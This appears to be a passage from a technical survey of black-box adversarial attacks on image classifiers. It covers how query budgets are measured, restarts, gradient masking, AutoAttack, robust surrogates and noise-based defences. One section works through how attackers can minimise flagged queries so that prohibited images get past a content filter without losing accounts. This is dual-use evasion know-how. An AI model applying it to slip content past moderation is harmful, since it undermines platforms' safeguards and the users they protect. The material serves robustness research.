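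The last column is $sA + (1-s)B$, where $A$ is the average number of queries over successes, $s$ is the success rate and $B$ is the budget. Neither average replaces the full success curve, which shows the share of images fooled within each number of queries. The curve crosses 50% at the median over all images, including failures. In the example, this median is 200 for every budget of at least 200, while the median over successes rises from 35 to 200 as the budget grows.

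### When the lower average belongs to the weaker attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues encountered this problem in untargeted attacks on Inception v3, with an $l_2$ radius of 5 and 10,000 queries per image. SimBA-DCT is the version of SimBA that adds wave patterns. The last two columns cover only the images on which SimBA-DCT, Square Attack and Bandits all succeeded.

| Attack | Failures | Average queries | Median | Average on shared successes | Median on shared successes |
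|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 564 | 647 | 552 |
| Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 385 | 352 | 181 |

On the images that both attacks fooled, Square Attack needed 46% fewer queries on average than SimBA-DCT. SimBA-DCT seems to need 41% fewer when each attack's average covers all of its own successes. SimBA-DCT's average hardly differs between the two comparisons, so the shared images are probably nearly all of its successes. If so, Square Attack fooled a further 28% of the images, at an average of roughly 2,800 queries each, which raised its average from 352 to 1,100.

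Counting every failure as 10,000 queries gives averages of about 3,970 for SimBA-DCT and 1,730 for Square Attack. This may overstate SimBA's average, because SimBA has no built-in radius. Andriushchenko and colleagues let it run and counted a success only if the perturbation was shorter than 5. An attacker could stop at that length, after roughly 900 queries, because SimBA makes no further progress there. The average would then be about 740 queries per image, but more than a third of the images would still be classified correctly. An average is therefore hard to interpret without the failure rate and the number of queries counted for each failure.

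The bias can also favour Square Attack. In targeted $l_2$ attacks on 200 images, with a limit of 60,000 queries, Square Attack averaged 19,794 queries and Bandits 20,489 on the images where they succeeded. Square Attack failed on 33.5% of the images and Bandits on 24.5%. If failures are counted at the full budget, Bandits has the lower average, at about 30,200 queries against 33,300.

Medians can also be misleading. In untargeted $l_\infty$ attacks on Inception v3, an attack based on evolution strategies had a median of 20 queries, slightly better than Square Attack's 24. But it averaged 424 queries, compared with 197 for Square Attack, and failed on 2.3% of images, compared with 0.3%.

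Success curves show differences that all these summaries can hide. On Inception v3, Square Attack's success rate was more than 10 percentage points above that of every other $l_\infty$ attack at budgets between 100 and 1,000 queries. By 10,000 queries, SignHunter was less than one point behind. Comparisons should therefore plot each attack's whole curve on the same images. Square Attack sets the size of its squares according to the query budget, so it needs a separate run for each budget plotted.

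### A few hard images take most of the queries

Square Attack's successful $l_\infty$ attacks on Inception v3 took 197 queries on average, but half of them took 24 or fewer. That half contributes at most 12 queries to the average, so the harder half accounts for at least 94% of the total.

Zheng and colleagues found the same imbalance when they sorted images by the number of queries each attack needed on ResNet-50. Some images defeated every attack or took a very large number of queries, and these tended to lie far from the decision boundary. The rough formula for gradient estimation suggests why distance costs so much. One sign step based on $q$ random directions lowers the loss by about $0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt{q}\,\|g\|_2$. If the loss falls in a straight line, an image at Euclidean distance $D$ from the boundary needs a drop of $D\|g\|_2$, so

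$$q \approx \left(\frac{D}{0.8\,\epsilon}\right)^2.$$

With a radius of 0.05, an image at a distance of 0.4 needs about 100 directions, and an image three times as far away needs about 900.

Results for a set of images are much more stable than results for single images. Zheng and colleagues compared five sets of 1,000 images and found nearly the same results for each, although images within a single class differed widely. Averaging over 1,000 images shrinks random variation by a factor of about 32. The average therefore predicts the result for another 1,000 images well, but not the result for a single image.

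### What a larger radius buys

The same formula implies that the number of queries is inversely proportional to the square of the radius. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack at the usual $l_\infty$ radius of 0.05, where the changes are visible, and at 4/255, where they are not.

| Network | Average queries at 0.05 | Average at 4/255 | Failures at 0.05 | Failures at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
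| VGG-16 | 31 | 424 | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 652 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Inception v3 | 197 | 1,013 | 0.3% | 5.4% |

The smaller radius is about a third of the larger one, so the formula predicts ten times as many queries. The actual increases were 14-fold, 9-fold and 5-fold. Square Attack doesn't estimate gradients, so the agreement may be partly luck. Survivor bias is probably part of the reason the increase was smaller on Inception v3, where the attack failed on more of the hard images and they dropped out of the average.

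Zheng and colleagues varied the radius for all their score-based attacks on ResNet-50. At 1/255, MCG and Square Attack had the highest success rate, 31%, and the Parsimonious attack reached 27%. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of images and every other attack on 100%, so the success rate can't rank those other attacks. Zheng and colleagues say that attacks using surrogates did better than the others at every radius, but at 1/255 MCG, which uses surrogates, only tied with Square Attack, which doesn't.

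Most of the failures at 1/255 probably occur because the search misses adversarial examples that exist. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, a set of mostly white-box attacks cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.9% to 17.8% at a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255. The two networks had different weights, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The same radius also allows less total change on a smaller image. An $l_\infty$ radius of 0.03 allows a total Euclidean change of 11.6 on a 224-pixel image but only 1.7 on a 32-pixel one. Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet photographs to widths between 32 and 400 pixels and found that attacks were less successful on the smaller ones.

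### What more queries buy

With enough queries, almost all the score-based attacks in BlackboxBench reached a high success rate on ResNet-50, so they differed mainly in how many queries they needed. The attacks that use surrogate models improved fastest and also lead the benchmark's overall ranking. AdvFlow, which draws its perturbations from a trained generative model, also reached a high success rate eventually, but it needed many queries on every image.

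For label-only attacks, Zheng and colleagues instead tracked the mean squared error between the altered image and the original. CISA reduced this error most in the first queries, and RayS also reached low values with few queries, while OPT and Sign-OPT still had large errors after many. Squared error is an imperfect measure for these $l_\infty$ attacks. RayS changes every pixel value by the same amount, so its mean squared error is the square of that amount, apart from the effect of clipping. An attack that concentrates its changes in a few pixels can have a lower error and still exceed the $l_\infty$ limit.

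Transfer attacks use their budget for gradient steps on the surrogate rather than queries, and more steps can make the results worse. Most of the transfer attacks levelled off after about 50 steps, but several that use momentum did best with 10 and then declined. Momentum adds earlier gradients to the current one, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that over many steps the accumulated gradients push the search in the wrong direction. Changing the step size or regularly resetting the momentum to zero brought the 50-step results close to the 10-step ones or above them.

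A few transfer attacks also need a larger radius than the rest because they try to add features of another class instead of just raising the loss. At a radius of 0.01, an ordinary attack changed the label of a dam photograph to "groyne", a similar structure. Four of the feature-based attacks failed at that radius but succeeded at 0.04. One of them, IAA, eventually produced visible bubble-like patterns that changed the label to "bubble".

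### Restarts

An attack that makes random choices may fail on one run and succeed on the next. Attackers therefore often run it several times and count the image as fooled if any run succeeds. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and 50 runs, this is $1 - 0.95^{50} = 0.92$.

That calculation applies to a single image. If one run fools 5% of a set of images, 50 runs will not necessarily fool 92% of them, because some images are harder to attack than others. Some may have no adversarial example within the radius, and restarts can't help with those. The table shows three invented sets of images with the same average success rate for a single run.

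| Chance of success per run | 1 run | 10 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every image | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% on half of the images, zero on the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 100% on one image in 20, zero on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For a given average, equal chances produce the best possible result, so 92% is an upper limit.

In practice, some images can be much more likely to be fooled than others. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack against an adversarially trained network on 1,000 MNIST images, ten times with different random seeds. The network's accuracy under attack averaged 87.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, or about one image. If each of the roughly 870 images still classified correctly had had a 5% chance of being fooled in each run, the standard deviation would have been about six images. Nearly all of them must therefore have had a much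 smaller chance.

Restarts also multiply the budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each in their main MNIST tests, so the attack could use up to a million queries on an image that the model kept classifying correctly. A comparison with a single run of 20,000 queries would therefore be between budgets that differ by a factor of 50.

### When some answers cost more than others

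A plain query count gives every query the same weight, whatever the answer. Someone trying to get a prohibited image past a content filter may lose an account each time the filter recognises it, but loses almost nothing when an image passes. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) call the queries that the filter recognises "flagged". They counted flagged queries for label-only attacks on a ResNet-50, treating each image's original class as the one the filter blocks. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a median Euclidean distance of 10.

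| Attack | Share flagged | Flagged queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| Boundary Attack | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| OPT | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |

Boundary Attack needs less than half as many total queries as OPT but only 23% fewer flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts so that readers can decide how to weight flagged and unflagged queries. The flagged share is even higher in an untargeted score-based attack, where every query except the last is flagged because the attack starts from the original image and stops at the first misclassification.

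Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, assign a cost of $c^*$ to each query that returns the original class and a cost of 1 to every other query:

$$\text{total cost} = c^* N_{\text{original}} + N_{\text{other}}.$$

Ordinary attacks implicitly assume that $c^*$ is 1. Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that mainly avoid flagged queries, and their version of HopSkipJump made about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. Salmani and colleagues apply these figures to the social network X, assuming that it suspends an account after 10 violations and allows 2,400 posts a day. The 100 flagged posts would use up 10 accounts, and the million unflagged ones about 400 if the attacker opened a new account whenever one reached its daily limit. On those figures, a flagged query uses up as much of an account as 240 unflagged ones.

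The first change modifies the binary search. The attack moves only $1/(c^*+1)$ of the way from the misclassified image towards the original, instead of querying the midpoint. With $c^* = 3$ and an interval of length 40, the first step is 10 rather than 20. Most steps then leave the image misclassified, which counts less against the query budget. The rare step that returns the original class counts more, but it narrows the search to a short interval.

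If the boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere on the line, the expected cost of halving the interval can be calculated. It is $(c^*+1)/2$ for binary search and

$$\frac{2c^*}{(c^*+1)\,H(1/(c^*+1))}$$

for the uneven search, where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the information, in bits, that one answer gives. The saving is only 3% at $c^* = 2$ but about half at 100 and 65% at 1,000. Salmani and colleagues measured a similar saving at $c^* = 1{,}000$, where binary search cost about 2.5 times as much. They describe their split as minimising the expected cost, but the same calculation gives a better one. At $c^* = 1{,}000$, steps of about 1/190 of the interval would cost a quarter less than steps of 1/1,001.

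The second change is to the random probes that attacks such as HopSkipJump use to estimate which way the boundary faces. When the probes are centred on the boundary, about half return the answer that uses more of the query budget. Salmani and colleagues move the centre slightly into the misclassified region, which makes those answers rarer, and give each one more weight in the estimate. HopSkipJump's own correction already weights the answers in the same ratio, so only the deliberate shift of the centre is new.

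Moving it too far would make nearly every answer the same, so the attacker would learn little. For a large image with a locally flat boundary, their formula puts the best share of answers that use more of the budget at about 2.4% when $c^* = 100$. At that share, the attacker can send about 1,500 shifted probes on the budget of 100 ordinary ones, which raises the estimate's cosine with the true direction by a factor of about 1.8.

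Salmani and colleagues tested the changes on 500 ImageNet images. The table gives median Euclidean distances for HopSkipJump on ResNet-50, and all versions in the same table row have the same total cost.

| $c^*$ | Total cost | Original | New search | New sampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.24 | 2.16 | 2.19 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 2.77 | 2.72 | 2.51 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 4.66 | 4.09 | 2.49 | 2.16 |
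| 1,000 | 250,000 | 23.72 | 19.07 | 14.62 | 12.28 |

For the same query budget, the two changes together reduce the perturbation size slightly at $c^* = 2$ and roughly halve it at 100 and 1,000. Sampling matters more than search because HopSkipJump uses 93% of its queries for probes. Salmani and colleagues put the gain from sampling alone at about 40% for the two higher values of $c^*$, with ResNet-50 results ranging from 27% to 47% across the three attacks they adapted this way. SurFree doesn't estimate a direction, so it can use only the new search, which cut its median perturbation size from 17.49 to 7.59 at $c^* = 1{,}000$.

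Even the improved HopSkipJump is far from the usual $l_2$ radius of 5 in the last row, where the budget allows only about 500 ordinary queries. The results for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, are harder to trust. The original HopSkipJump doesn't use $c^*$, so its distance should depend only on how many queries the budget allows. Yet its median distance was higher with the larger budget, at 18.3 for about 6,700 queries and 4.2 for about 3,000.

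## How reliable the attacks are on robust models

Most of the success rates so far come from undefended networks, where the best attacks cause nearly every image to be misclassified. Results on models trained to resist manipulation are harder to interpret. An attack may fail either because no misclassified image exists within the allowed radius or because the search missed one.

White-box attacks nearly always follow gradients, so gradient masking can make them fail where a random search succeeds. When a model is actually robust, black-box attacks find far fewer adversarial examples than gradient attacks do. An attacker who has the model's weights can also run black-box attacks such as Square Attack, and so should never do worse than a black-box attacker.

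### When gradients mislead

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes many small steps along the gradient and moves the image back inside the radius whenever a step leaves it. One run can get stuck, so evaluators often restart it from several random points.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared PGD with black-box attacks on an MNIST classifier trained against $l_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3. They limited the Euclidean length of the change instead, and allowed the black-box attacks 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the classifier's robust accuracy under each attack.

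| Attack | $l_2$ radius 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 run | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 restarts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a radius of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts gives an estimate of 36.0% for the model's robust accuracy, but a single run of Square Attack shows that it is at most 2.4%.

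Thresholding may explain this. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so a model can resist changes of 0.3 by treating every value below about 0.3 as black and every value above about 0.7 as white. Within those ranges the output hardly changes, so the gradient is close to zero. An $l_2$ limit of 2.5 still lets an attacker raise 25 black pixels by 0.5 each, which takes them well out of the flat range, but PGD can't tell from the gradient at a black pixel that this would work. Square Attack doesn't use the gradient. Its $l_2$ version concentrates the change in a few places and measures the effect on the output.

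SignHunter's failure fits the same explanation. It changes all 784 pixel values by the same amount, and at a radius of 2.5 that amount is only 0.09, far smaller than the changes the model had learned to ignore. Bandits, which estimates gradients from scores, does about as well as PGD with 100 restarts at the two larger radii, but much worse than Square Attack. An attack has to make changes large enough to cross the flat region to get past the masking.

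The defences clean logit pairing and logit squeezing are another example. The first trains a model to give different images similar logits, and the second trains it to keep its logits small. Other researchers had already broken both, but on MNIST they needed up to 10,000 PGD restarts. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack once per image, with at most 20,000 queries. The table again shows robust accuracy, with an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. "Many restarts" means 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

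| Defence | PGD, 1 run | PGD, many restarts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

On MNIST, Square Attack got a similar result with much less computation, since 10,000 restarts would take 100,000 gradients even with only ten steps per restart. But on the CIFAR-10 model with logit squeezing, it was weaker than PGD with 100 restarts, leaving 7.2% of images correctly classified compared with PGD's 1.7%.

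### The same digits with a million queries

The MNIST classifier that did badly under an $l_2$ limit is hard to fool under the $l_\infty$ limit it was trained for. Its developers published it as a challenge, with a radius of 0.3 and no limit on queries. Roith and colleagues attacked it with consensus-based optimisation (CBO), which moves a population of candidates towards a weighted average, and compared the result with earlier attempts.

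| Attack | Needs the weights | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Local Attack | Yes | 88.0% |
| Square Attack | No | 88.25% |
| CBO | No | 88.53% |
| PGD | Yes | 89.62% |
| SignHunter | No | 91.47% |
| Best black-box entry, 2017 | No | 92.76% |

Roith and colleagues gave CBO the same budget as Square Attack, a million queries per image. They split it into five runs of 10,000 to 400,000 queries instead of 50 equal runs, because they found that longer runs often succeeded where shorter ones had failed. The two attacks' results differ by about 28 images in 10,000.

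The best three attacks work on different principles, but their results are within about half a percentage point of one another. That agreement is much better evidence of real robustness than the failure of any one attack. But under the $l_2$ limit, the strongest and weakest attacks on the same classifier were more than 90 points apart. Gradient masking therefore depends on the norm and radius as well as the model, so a test under one limit can't rule it out under another.

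Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked a second MNIST model, trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The best white-box attack had reduced the model's accuracy to 93.33%, and Square Attack reduced it to 92.58%. A black-box attack can therefore find a few adversarial examples that the best white-box attack missed, even on a highly robust model.

A million queries yields many more gradient measurements on MNIST than on larger images. Measuring every coordinate of an MNIST gradient takes 1,568 queries, so a million queries allow more than 600 complete gradients, enough for a full white-box attack. On a 224-pixel colour image, they allow only three. The MNIST results show what black-box search can do when queries are almost unlimited, and they are weak evidence of what it can do on ImageNet.

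### Why AutoAttack includes Square Attack

Evaluators can't know in advance whether a new defence masks gradients, so they combine attacks that fail for different reasons. AutoAttack, the best-known combination, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call it the de facto standard for benchmarking robustness. Its parts are:

1. APGD (automatic PGD) with the cross-entropy loss. This is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, periodically halving it and returning to the best image found so far.
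2. APGD with a second loss, the difference-of-logits ratio.
3. Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
4. Square Attack.

The second loss guards against a common cause of vanishing gradients. If $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, the loss is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

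Suppose the logits are 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. The ratio is $-4/8 = -0.5$. A defence that multiplies every logit by ten changes neither the predictions nor the ratio, but it reduces one minus the probability of the correct class from 0.018 to about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to that quantity, so an attack that relies on cross-entropy has almost no signal to use.

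AutoAttack runs the four attacks in sequence and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. This order affects how many passes through the network an image needs. Scionis and colleagues report an average of fewer than 200 when the first attack breaks a model completely, and roughly 9,700 for an image that withstands all four attacks.

The first three attacks all depend on gradients, so gradient masking can defeat them together, and a fourth gradient attack would add little. Square Attack needs only the model's scores. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that it was stronger than the white-box attacks on all nine MNIST models in the AutoAttack tests. If a black-box attack fools a model on images where the gradient attacks failed, the evaluator should suspect that the gradients are unreliable and design a new attack for that defence.

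### When the robustness is real

Black-box attacks look much weaker on large adversarially trained models. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024, revised February 2026) directly compares attacks on nine defended ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Each attack was untargeted, with an $l_\infty$ radius of 4/255, and was tested on 5,000 images. The table shows attack success rates on seven of the models. TREMBA and BASES, which combine queries with surrogates, used undefended surrogates here.

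| Target | Parameters (millions) | AutoAttack | Square Attack | TREMBA | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.06% | 2.36% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 3.56% | 2.83% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.22% | 2.35% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.34% | 1.38% |
| Swin-B | 88 | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.14% | 0.96% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.47% | 1.16% |
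| Swin-L | 197 | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.25% | 1.26% |

On an undefended ResNet-50, at the same radius, TREMBA succeeded on 89.56% of images and BASES on 81.08%. Adversarial training reduced both to below 4%. The nine transfer attacks tested on both versions of ResNet-50 had success rates below 3% on the defended one.

Square Attack performed best, but it found only 32% to 41% as many vulnerable images as AutoAttack on each model. On the defended ResNet-50, AutoAttack fooled a further 28% of images. Those images have adversarial examples within the radius that Square Attack missed. The model's ordinary accuracy is a little over 60%. Using Square Attack alone, an evaluator would have estimated its robust accuracy at slightly more than 50%, but the RobustBench leaderboard lists it as 34.96%.

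Some of this gap comes from the query budget. Djilani and colleagues allowed Square Attack only 1,000 queries per image, in a single run. When Yatsura and colleagues tested the original version of the attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, going from 1,000 to 5,000 queries let it fool about another 9% of images. With more queries, Square Attack would probably have fooled more ImageNet images too, but how many more is unknown.

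Square Attack is a better guide to how the models rank. It orders the seven exactly as AutoAttack does, although the last four are so close that their order could easily be due to chance. TREMBA and BASES don't reproduce AutoAttack's ranking.

### Size, architecture and type of defence

The first three models in the table had ordinary adversarial training and differ mainly in size. From the smallest to the largest, AutoAttack's success rate fell by about 8 percentage points and Square Attack's by 5. The transfer attacks showed no such trend. Several succeeded slightly more often on WideResNet-50-2 than on ResNet-18, perhaps because their surrogate was also a WideResNet-50-2.

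The other four models had a stronger training recipe, with heavy data augmentation, extensive pretraining and weight averaging. Within this group, more than doubling the model size lowered Square Attack's success rate by less than half a percentage point. The rate was also similar for a convolutional network and a transformer of the same size, at 8.90% for ConvNeXt-B and 8.71% for Swin-B. This is good evidence that Square Attack is a universal procedure, because the same settings gave nearly the same result on two architectures trained the same way. Djilani and colleagues conclude that heavy augmentation is the best defence against black-box attacks, but the recipe includes several other changes, so the experiment can't show which change matters.

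One defence, which combines an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one to improve accuracy on unaltered images, did worse against black-box attacks than its leaderboard rank suggests. AutoAttack succeeded on 25.48% of images, the lowest rate of all nine models. BASES succeeded on only 4.77%, but that was more than on the plain adversarially trained ResNet-50. Djilani and colleagues suggest that attacks built on ordinary surrogates exploit the ordinary model in the combination. A ranking based on one set of attacks doesn't always hold for another.

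### Why more queries help so little

Djilani and colleagues also gave the two hybrid attacks larger budgets against the defended ResNet-50. At a radius of 4/255, quadrupling the iterations raised TREMBA's success rate from 3.56% to 5.24%. For BASES, they quadrupled the work on the surrogates rather than the queries to the target, and the success rate fell from 2.83% to 2.56%. At a radius of 16/255, doubling the queries raised BASES from 13.76% to 14.05% and TREMBA from 32.67% to 37.78%. Djilani and colleagues call the effect of extra queries negligible, which is fair for BASES but less so for TREMBA. Even with twice the queries at 16/255, TREMBA fooled fewer images than AutoAttack did at 4/255.

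More queries don't widen the range of perturbations that these two attacks can produce. That range comes from undefended networks, so the perturbations target weaknesses that adversarial training has largely removed.

Square Attack doesn't have this limitation, but adversarial training makes it harder for the attack to succeed by moving the decision boundary further from the image. The table applies the earlier rough formula for gradient estimation, $(D/0.8\epsilon)^2$ random directions at Euclidean distance $D$, to a 224-pixel image with a radius of 4/255.

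| Distance to the boundary | Directions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 25,000 |
| 4 | 102,000 |
| More than 4.9 | No number is enough |

In the last row, even the exact signs of the gradient wouldn't lower the loss enough. The number of queries needed grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the queries extends the attack's reach by only 41%. On an undefended network, most images lie so close to the boundary that a modest query budget is enough for nearly all of them. On a robust model, many lie in the middle rows, where a gradient attack can succeed but a query attack runs out of budget. Square Attack is more efficient than this formula implies, and real losses don't fall linearly, so the figures illustrate the problem but don't predict Square Attack's results.

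### Robust models as surrogates

An attacker can also download a defended model and use it as the surrogate. Djilani and colleagues repeated their attacks with adversarially trained surrogates, including a Swin-B for BASES. The table shows success rates for BASES and for GHOST, a transfer attack that randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections to make one model act like many.

| Target | BASES, ordinary surrogates | BASES, robust | GHOST, ordinary surrogate | GHOST, robust |
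|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 81.08% | 17.94% | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| ResNet-18, defended | 2.36% | 11.95% | 1.13% | 14.15% |
| ConvNeXt-L, defended | 1.16% | 12.02% | 0.48% | 9.23% |
| Swin-L, defended | 1.26% | 12.55% | 0.53% | 8.16% |

With robust surrogates, BASES succeeded ten times as often on Swin-L as with ordinary ones, overtaking Square Attack's 8.65% success rate. It improved almost as much on ConvNeXt-L and ResNet-18, which are not close relatives of the Swin-B surrogate as Swin-L is, so a surrogate's robustness apparently matters more than its architecture family. A comparison of gradients over 1,000 images supports this. The gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures were very different.

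Averaged over all the attacks, the same surrogates lowered the success rate on the undefended ResNet-50 by about 35 percentage points and raised it on the defended models by about 6. An attacker therefore has to guess whether the target is robust or use queries to find out.

LGV, a transfer attack that first retrains its surrogate at a high learning rate, gained almost nothing from using a robust surrogate. Its success rate on Swin-L rose only from 1.10% to 1.57%. The retraining had removed the robustness that made the surrogate useful. Djilani and colleagues found that the retrained copies had zero robust accuracy, whereas GHOST's variants of the same surrogate kept 51.54% on average.

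The best of these results is less than half of AutoAttack's 25.98% on Swin-L. Robust surrogates narrow the gap between black-box and white-box attacks, but much of it remains.

### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled, since anyone can check the altered image with one query. A failed attack shows only that one search, with one budget and one set of random choices, found nothing. Djilani and colleagues point out that calculating the true robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so evaluators normally have to settle for the upper bound that attacks provide.

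Failed attacks still help show how much effort an attack takes. If a service allows 1,000 queries per image and an attacker uses Square Attack, the 16.05% success rate on the defended ResNet-50 is a reasonable estimate of the risk, but a poor estimate of the model's robustness. It could become obsolete as soon as someone publishes a better search method or surrogate model.

An attack can also fail because its code is faulty. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, a benchmark that compared 102 gradient-based attacks on nine networks. Every attack had the same total budget of forward passes, which compute the network's scores, and backward passes, which compute gradients. AttackBench rated each attack by how close it came to the smallest perturbations found by any attack, with 100% as the best possible rating. On CIFAR-10, one library's version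 of APGD got 90.9% and another's got 26%. Such differences often came from details like the loss function and the number of restarts. AttackBench doesn't cover black-box attacks, but they also come in several implementations, and a weak one would also make a model look robust.

### Choosing attacks to run together

AutoAttack's results are upper bounds too, and newer combinations of attacks sometimes improve on them. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from a pool of gradient attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation. Their procedure repeatedly adds an attack or gives more queries to one already chosen, whichever improves the result most per extra query. They chose the ensembles using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. The largest ensemble used 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. The table shows the number of test models on which it was at least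 as strong as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Over a range of radii | At AutoAttack's usual radius |
|---|---|---|
| $l_1$ | 13 | 10 |
| $l_2$ | 12 | 13 |
| $l_\infty$ | 10 | 5 |

On one ImageNet model with an $l_2$ radius of 3, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the new ensemble left 15.5%, so AutoAttack's result overstated the model's robustness by nearly five points. Under the $l_\infty$ norm at its usual radius, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average.

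The choice of radius also affects which model looks best. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten radii, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the $l_2$ ranking. They therefore recommend measuring robust accuracy over the whole range of radii. To save work, they suggest that an evaluator can reject a new defence if its accuracy after 4,000 passes is already lower, at every radius, than an established defence's accuracy after 12,000. More passes can only lower the new defence's measured accuracy. But the established defence's measured accuracy is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it further, so the comparison is reliable only if the attacks work about equally well on both models.

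None of the new ensembles contains a black-box attack, yet they match AutoAttack on most models, which suggests that Square Attack adds little when the gradients are reliable. It is more useful against defences that obscure gradients or contain non-differentiable steps, which Scionis and colleagues acknowledge their gradient-only pool can't reliably evaluate. They say that black-box attacks could be added to the pool once there is a common way to measure how much computation each attack uses, since a black-box query involves no backward pass.

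## Defences that distort or track queries

Query attacks rely on a model's responses, so a service can defend the model without retraining it by distorting or withholding those responses. It can add noise, alter the scores it returns, or store past queries and refuse near-copies. These defences are easy to add to an existing model, but most leave the decision boundary almost unchanged, so the adversarial images still exist and are only harder to find.

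### Noise in the input

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\nu$ to every image before the model classifies it. Two queries with the same image then return slightly different scores, which can mislead random search.

| Image | True margin | Noise | Returned margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
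| Starting image | 0.30 | +0.02 | 0.32 | Store |
| Proposal 1 | 0.34 | −0.06 | 0.28 | Accept |
| Proposal 2 | 0.29 | +0.01 | 0.30 | Reject |

Proposal 1 moves the image further from misclassification, but the attack keeps it because the returned margin falls. Proposal 2 would bring the image closer to misclassification than it was before Proposal 1, but the attack rejects it because its returned margin is not below the misleadingly low reading of 0.28.

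The attacker can query each image $k$ times and average the answers. If the noise in each answer is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, but every proposal now takes $k$ queries. For two images whose true margins differ by $\Delta$, the chance of ranking them wrongly is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{k}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\Delta = 0.04$.

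| Answers averaged | Noise in the average | Chance of a wrong decision | Proposals in 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 29% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 13% | 2,500 |
| 25 | 0.010 | 0.2% | 400 |

Whether averaging repeated queries is worthwhile depends on the attack. Qin and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with $\nu = 0.02$, an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.05 and 10,000 queries in total. Averaging ten answers cut Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1% but raised NES's slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%. NES already averages over many random directions. A query in a new direction reduces the noise about as much as a repeated query and also gives new information about the gradient.

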